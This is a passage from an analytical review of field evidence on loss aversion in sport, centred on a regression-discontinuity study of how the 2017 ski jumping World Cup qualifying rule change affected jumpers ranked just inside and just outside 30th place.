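| Berger and Pope, experiment | Key presses | Rival's score | None |
| Pope and Schweitzer, golf | Putts holed | Par | None |
| Klein Teeselink and colleagues, four sports | Matches won | Rival's score | None |
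| Pipke, professional games | Games won | Rival's score | None reported in the abstract |
| Easton and Pinder, basketball | Games won | Rival's score, for favourites and underdogs | Betting odds |
| Schneemann and Deutscher, soccer | Substitutes' effort | Current result | Inequality between the teams before the match |
| Gutierrez and colleagues, simulation and bank | Time worked, loans sold | A winning position held earlier | None |
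| Bartling and colleagues, soccer | Cards and substitutions | Expected result | Betting odds |
| Backus and others, eBay | Leaving the site | Expectation of winning | Time as highest bidder |

The two studies that used betting odds to measure whether a team was ahead of or behind expectations recorded wins, cards and substitutions, which depend on much besides effort. The studies with better measures of effort used the score or an earlier lead as the reference point. Combining betting odds with the tracking data that basketball leagues already collect would allow a more direct test. If players use the score as their reference point, favourites and underdogs should both run harder when they are slightly behind at half-time. If players instead use what they expected before the game, favourites should run harder than underdogs at the same score.

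## Ski jumping before and after the 2017 rule change

None of the field studies so far could vary how easily athletes noticed the reference point. Krumer and colleagues were able to study this when the men's ski jumping World Cup changed its qualifying rules in 2017, which made the cutoff at rank 30 easier to recognise. After the change, jumpers just inside the top 30 did much better than those just outside it, but they had not done clearly better before.

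### Fifty jumpers and thirty places

The World Cup is the sport's main international series, run by the International Ski Federation (FIS). At an ordinary event, a qualification round reduces the field to 50. These 50 jump once in the first round, the best 30 jump again in the second, and the two scores together determine the result. Qualifying scores do not carry over, so all 50 start the first round level. Only the 30 who reach the second round receive prize money, from 100 Swiss francs for 30th place to 10,000 for the winner. A jumper who only just reaches the second round gains little directly, but he gets another jump to move up.

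The qualifying rank doesn't affect the starting order either. Under the 2018–19 World Cup rules (FIS, 2018), jumpers with World Cup points start the first round in reverse order of the season standings. The jumpers ranked 30th and 31st in qualifying therefore don't differ systematically in when they start, or in the wind they face as a result. The Four Hills Tournament is an exception because its knockout format pairs jumpers by qualifying rank. Krumer and colleagues used only ordinary events on normal and large hills.

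Through the 2016–17 season, the top ten jumpers in the World Cup standings qualified automatically and everyone else competed for the other 40 places, so a jumper listed 20th in qualifying was effectively 30th. From 2017–18, everyone had to qualify, so a jumper's listed rank matched his effective rank.

FIS argued that the top ten no longer needed protection because scoring now adjusted for wind and the starting gate, according to its report from the meeting that approved a trial (FIS, 2018). Some of the ten had also been skipping the qualification, which caused complaints, according to FIS's *No pre-qualified athletes in Ski Jumping anymore* (2018). Neither reason for the change concerns jumpers around 30th place, so the change was exogenous for them.

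Krumer and colleagues assume that a jumper ranked in the top 30 before the event expects to be in the top 30 after the first round, while one ranked 31st or worse expects to be eliminated. The first jumper therefore has more to lose. They treat the rule change as a change in salience because jumpers knew both ranks in both periods and only had to add ten. The ten prequalified jumpers were also easy to see, since the official start list for Engelberg in December 2016, FIS's *Start List Qualification* (2016), showed them in a separate block marked "Prequalified". On this view, the jumper listed 20th had the same information as a jumper listed 30th a year later but thought less about the cutoff.

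### Rank 30 against rank 31

The data cover 4,790 first-round jumps at 97 events in the 2015 to 2020 seasons, with each season named after the year it ended. Of these jumps, 2,629 at 53 events came before the rule change and 2,161 at 44 events came after it. The main outcome is whether the jumper reached the second round.

Krumer and colleagues used regression discontinuity in each period separately, with the model

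Y = a + τ · 1(rank ≤ 30) + f(rank) + error.

Y is 1 if the jumper advances and 0 otherwise. The function f(rank) captures the ordinary decline in results as rank worsens, and τ is the extra gap between ranks 30 and 31.

The table shows two estimates of the gap, in percentage points. The first treats a jumper's side of the cutoff as random within a narrow window of ranks and compares the shares who advance. The second fits a line on each side of the cutoff and gives more weight to the ranks nearest it.

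| Comparison | Gap before the change | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 30 and rank 31 | 7.5 (p = 0.516) | 29.5 (p = 0.008) |
| Ranks 29–30 and 31–32 | 6.1 (p = 0.476) | 26.6 (p < 0.001) |
| Widest window with similar jumpers on both sides | 10.0 (p = 0.102) | 18.7 (p < 0.001) |
| Fitted lines | 4.6 (p = 0.669) | 27.4 (p = 0.003) |
| Fitted lines, controlling for season points and home events | 4.7 (p = 0.556) | 30.2 (p = 0.001) |
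| The same, also controlling for the previous result | 4.3 (p = 0.650) | 28.8 (p = 0.005) |

Krumer and colleagues widened the window of ranks in each period until the jumpers on its two sides began to differ in season points, previous result or home advantage. The widest window covers ranks 28 to 33 before the rule change and 26 to 35 after it.

Dropping one place at the cutoff lowered the chance of advancing by 27 to 30 percentage points, compared with about two points elsewhere in the rankings. One place at the cutoff therefore made as much difference as 13 or 14 places would normally make.

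The result also rests on few jumps. The closest comparison has 104 jumps before the change and 89 after it, 47 by jumpers ranked 30th and 42 by jumpers ranked 31st. If three fewer jumpers ranked 30th and three more ranked 31st had advanced after the change, the gap would have been 16 percentage points instead of 29.5. The small sample limits the earlier comparison just as much. If the true gap before the change was 15 percentage points, a comparison of 104 jumps would have found a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

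### Distance and style

Whether a jumper advances depends on how others perform, and a tiny difference in score can decide it. Krumer and colleagues therefore also looked at points for distance and style. After the change, jumpers ranked 30th scored 7.8 more distance points than those ranked 31st (p = 0.010). On a large hill, where a metre is worth 1.8 points, this is over four metres. The advantage was 5.6 points when comparing two ranks on each side of the cutoff and 4.3 points when comparing five. Before the change, all three differences were between −0.2 and 1.2 points, and none was significant.

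Judges' expectations can explain little of the result. Judges give the style points, and earlier research has found that ski jumping judges are somewhat biased, so they might mark a jumper more generously if he had qualified in the top 30. But the gap in style points after the change was between 0.7 and 0.9 points, far smaller than the gap in distance, which judges cannot affect.

Unlike distance points, the total score that decides who advances includes compensation for wind and gate. On total score, jumpers ranked 26th to 30th beat those ranked 31st to 35th by 3.1 points before the change and 4.6 points after it. The increase of 1.5 points has a standard error of roughly 2.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

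### Did the gap really grow?

To show that loss aversion depends on salience, a study must test whether the gap grew after the rule change by more than chance would explain. Finding a significant gap after the change but not before it isn't enough. Suppose the gap was 15 points before the change and 20 after, each with a standard error of 9. The p-values would be about 0.10 and 0.03, although the two gaps are nearly the same.

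With fitted lines, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −13 to 22 points before the change and from about 10 to 45 points after it. A constant gap of 15 points is compatible with both intervals.

Krumer and colleagues test whether the gap grew between the two periods by putting both into one regression and estimating the change. This difference-in-discontinuities design is the only one of their tests that addresses salience itself.

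| Controls | Growth of the gap | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 10.2 | 0.081 |
| Season points and home events | 20.8 points | 10.2 | 0.044 |
| The same and the previous result | 21.9 points | 12.5 | 0.080 |

All three estimates are large, but only one is significant at the 5 percent level. Without controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 38 points, so the rule change may have had a very large effect or almost none. The evidence that a gap existed after the change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that there was none before.

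The growth in the gap also depends on how many ranks one includes. Between ranks 30 and 31, the gap grew by 22 points, and a rough calculation that treats every jump as independent gives a p-value of about 0.12. With two ranks on each side, the gap grew by 20.5 points (p ≈ 0.04). With five, it grew by only about 6 points, from 12.8 to 18.7 (p ≈ 0.35).

The last comparison is less reliable because jumpers on the two sides of the wider window differed in ability before the change. But it highlights how narrow the effect is. The next table shows the percentage of jumpers who reached the second round, by rank before the event.

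| Rank before the event | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| 21–25 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 26–30 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
| 31–35 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| 36–40 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| 41–45 | 23.2 | 27.0 |

After the change, jumpers ranked 26th to 30th advanced about as often as those ranked 21st to 25th. If the chance of advancing had fallen evenly from ranks 21–25 to ranks 36–40, about 54 percent of the 26–30 group and 44 percent of the 31–35 group would have advanced. The actual rates were 11 and 2 percentage points higher, respectively. So the gap between the two groups seems to come from jumpers inside the top 30 doing unusually well, as the "more to lose" argument predicts, and much less from those outside giving up.

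Nearly all of this advantage comes from the ranks right next to the cutoff. The published averages imply that, after the change, jumpers ranked 26th to 28th advanced about 13 percentage points more often than those ranked 33rd to 35th. The groups are seven ranks apart on average, and the ordinary decline over that distance is about 14 percentage points, which accounts for the whole gap without loss aversion.

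Krumer and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in wider windows to diminishing sensitivity, but a place in the second round is the same prize for the jumper ranked 27th as for the one ranked 30th. About a third of the 26–30 group went out in the first round, so the jumper ranked 27th had little reason to feel safe. If he did expect to reach the second round, he should also have had more to lose. It seems more likely that attention to the cutoff fades very quickly with distance, or that chance made the gap between ranks 30 and 31 look larger than it is.

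### Were the jumpers comparable?

The method requires jumpers just inside and just outside the top 30 to be equally good. Krumer and colleagues compared them on three characteristics known before each event, which were World Cup points, the result of the previous event and whether the jumper was competing at home. They found no significant differences at the cutoff in either period. After the change, jumpers ranked 30th had on average 15 fewer World Cup points than those ranked 31st (p = 0.882), so the better-ranked group did not appear stronger. Controlling for these three characteristics makes the estimated gap slightly larger.

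With 89 jumps, however, the test would miss a fairly large difference in ability. World Cup points vary so much among jumpers around these ranks that the margin of error for the comparison is about 70 points, more than half the average for the 26–30 group.

Jumpers also did not cluster on one side of the cutoff, which would have suggested that some could deliberately secure a top-30 rank. Doing so would be nearly impossible anyway, because a jumper's rank depends on everyone else's jump.

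Another check compared ranks 20 and 21, and ranks 40 and 41, where no gap should exist. In the closest comparisons, the gaps were 5.0 and 11.9 points before the rule change and 13.6 and −9.1 points after it. None was significant, which is reassuring, but their size shows how noisy the data are. Chance alone can apparently produce a gap of more than ten points, and the 29.5-point gap at the real cutoff is about twice the largest gap in this check.

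Two of the placebo comparisons were significant, both in the widest windows. Krumer and colleagues discount them because the jumpers on the two sides differed in ability.

One of these two has another possible meaning. If jumpers went by the listed rank before the change, the gap should have been between effective ranks 40 and 41, which the list showed as 30 and 31. The group averages offer some evidence of this. Before the change, 40.4 percent of jumpers effectively ranked 36th to 40th advanced, compared with 23.2 percent of those ranked 41st to 45th. This 17 percentage-point drop is almost as large as the 19-point drop at the real cutoff after the change.

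The closer comparisons give estimates between 7 and 12 points, with p-values around 0.3 or higher. Krumer and colleagues take this as evidence that jumpers did not go by the listed rank. But with fitted lines, the confidence interval of about −16 to 30 points includes a gap as large as the one they found later at rank 30. The old rule may have hidden the reference point or moved it to the wrong place for some jumpers. In the second case, the cutoff was salient all along, and the 2017 rule changed which jumpers were next to it.

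### What else changed in 2017

The new rule made the ten best jumpers go through qualification, where they had little reason to do their best. Maciej Kot, who had finished fifth in the previous World Cup, predicted before the season that top jumpers would treat it as a training jump and wear their training suits. In Interia's *Pjongczang 2018. Maciej Kot*, he complained that FIS had chosen a penalty for missing qualification rather than a reward for doing well. He seems to have been partly right about effort. Krumer and colleagues found that, after the change, jumpers from the top ten of the standings finished only 12th in qualifying on average.

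Some strong jumpers must therefore have ended up much further down the list. Between the two periods, the average number of World Cup points rose from 86 to 111 in the 26–30 group and from 68 to 96 in the 31–35 group, even though jumpers overall had fewer points because there were fewer events. The increases are not statistically significant, but a few top jumpers placed this far down the list would produce this pattern. They would also help explain why the 26–30 group advanced more often after the change (p = 0.010).

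Krumer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is why they compare jumpers within each period. A star who holds back is about as likely to finish 31st as 30th, so holding back should not create a gap between the two ranks. They also point out that the 33 athletes who made half of the jumps from ranks 26–35 before the change still made 42 percent of them afterwards.

The new list changed what a rank meant as well as how salient it was, because the top ten can now finish behind weaker jumpers. Suppose three of them hold back and finish behind the jumper ranked 30th. All three will probably beat him in the first round, so he is really closer to 33rd. Under the old rule, his effective rank already placed all ten ahead of him. A jumper who knows about this difference should adjust his expectation. The adjustment would be almost the same at ranks 30 and 31, so it does not explain the gap.

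FIS changed several other rules in the same period:

- It stopped sealing approved suits with a marker and began to check them before and after jumps. Two-piece underwear became compulsory, as FIS's *Ski Jumping* (2017) reported.
- It redefined hill sizes to reduce the pressure on landing. Holuch (2017), in *The 38th Forum Nordicum in Klingenthal (Deutschland)*, described the equipment changes that winter as minor.
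- In February 2018, the qualifying jump in Willingen began to count toward a separate ranking with a €25,000 prize, in a format described in FIS's *New competition format* (2017).
- From November 2018, the winner of each qualification received 3,000 Swiss francs, a plan announced in FIS's *Prize money in the qualification* (2018).

None of these changes treats the 30th jumper differently from the 31st, so none is a likely cause of the gap. The last two did give jumpers more reason to take qualifying seriously. FIS also wrote in *Planica 7 at the World Cup final* (2018) that interest in the qualification had grown dramatically since the new rule. If television and coaches now paid more attention to the results, jumpers may have thought more about their rank, regardless of the number listed beside their name. That would still be a kind of salience, but it would not come from the listed rank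 matching the real one.

### What the jumpers expected

Krumer and colleagues use rank to infer what the jumpers expected and whether they had the cutoff in mind, since nobody asked the jumpers directly. Rank is a rough guide to both. A jumper who comes 31st after reaching the second round all season will probably expect to reach it again, while one who comes 30th after a string of early exits may not. It would be useful to split the sample by how often each jumper had advanced that season. If expectations are the reference point, they should depend on this record as well as on a single qualifying jump.

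Realistic expectations also differ very little at the cutoff. Even after the change, 47 percent of jumpers ranked 31st to 35th advanced, so a jumper ranked 31st had no good reason to consider himself eliminated. Suppose the large gap is real and jumpers have learned about it, so that those ranked 30th expect a 70 percent chance of advancing and those ranked 31st a 40 percent chance. With η = 1 and λ = 2, their stakes in the prior-expectation model are 2.7 and 2.4 times the prize, a difference of 12.5 percent. Extra effort would have to be extremely productive for this difference to create a gap of 30 percentage points in the chance of advancing, and in ski jumping it probably isn't. The stakes would differ more if jumpers saw themselves as either advancing or eliminated, but then their reference point would not be a realistic expectation.

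Jumpers also often had newer information than their qualifying rank, because FIS rules required a trial round before the competition if qualification took place on an earlier day. A jumper who came 30th on Friday could jump again on Saturday and compare his new result with everyone else's. If expectations adjust as quickly as Gill and Prowse estimated, the trial should have replaced much of what he had learned from qualification. Comparing events that had a trial in between with events that held qualification on the same day would show whether the gap depends on the qualifying rank being the jumper's most recent result.

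Confidence could produce the same gap without any loss aversion. A jumper who sees himself in the top 30 may jump more freely because he feels he belongs there or has already shown he can reach it. Differences in risk-taking could also explain the gap. A jumper who expects to be eliminated might attempt a more aggressive take-off and spoil the jump, in which case the gap would reflect his choice of technique rather than his effort.

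Salience can play a part in all of these explanations, because a jumper has to notice that he is inside the top 30 before it can make him confident. Even a convincing increase in the gap would show only that the listed rank matters, not that it matters through loss aversion. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure how loss-averse each jumper is or what he was trying to do.

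### Earlier versions and limits

The main finding has stayed the same, but the explanation for it has changed. The abstract for the Frisch Centre's *Frisch seminar* (2024) did not mention expectations. In the 2025 paper's conclusion, Krumer and colleagues write that the change in salience creates different performance expectations. The more cautious wording of the October 2025 abstract suits the evidence better, since the data record ranks and jumps. The study does not appear to have a journal version yet, as RePEc's *Alex Krumer*, his author page in an index of economics research, lists it only as a working paper.

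Krumer and colleagues are cautious about generalizing the result beyond ski jumping. They note that all the athletes were men, that a jump takes a few seconds and demands unusual concentration and skill, and that a small mistake can cause serious injury. They also argue that the unusual setting is an advantage, because few others allow such a test.

The women's World Cup could provide a second test. According to Holuch, it introduced new qualifying rules in the same winter.
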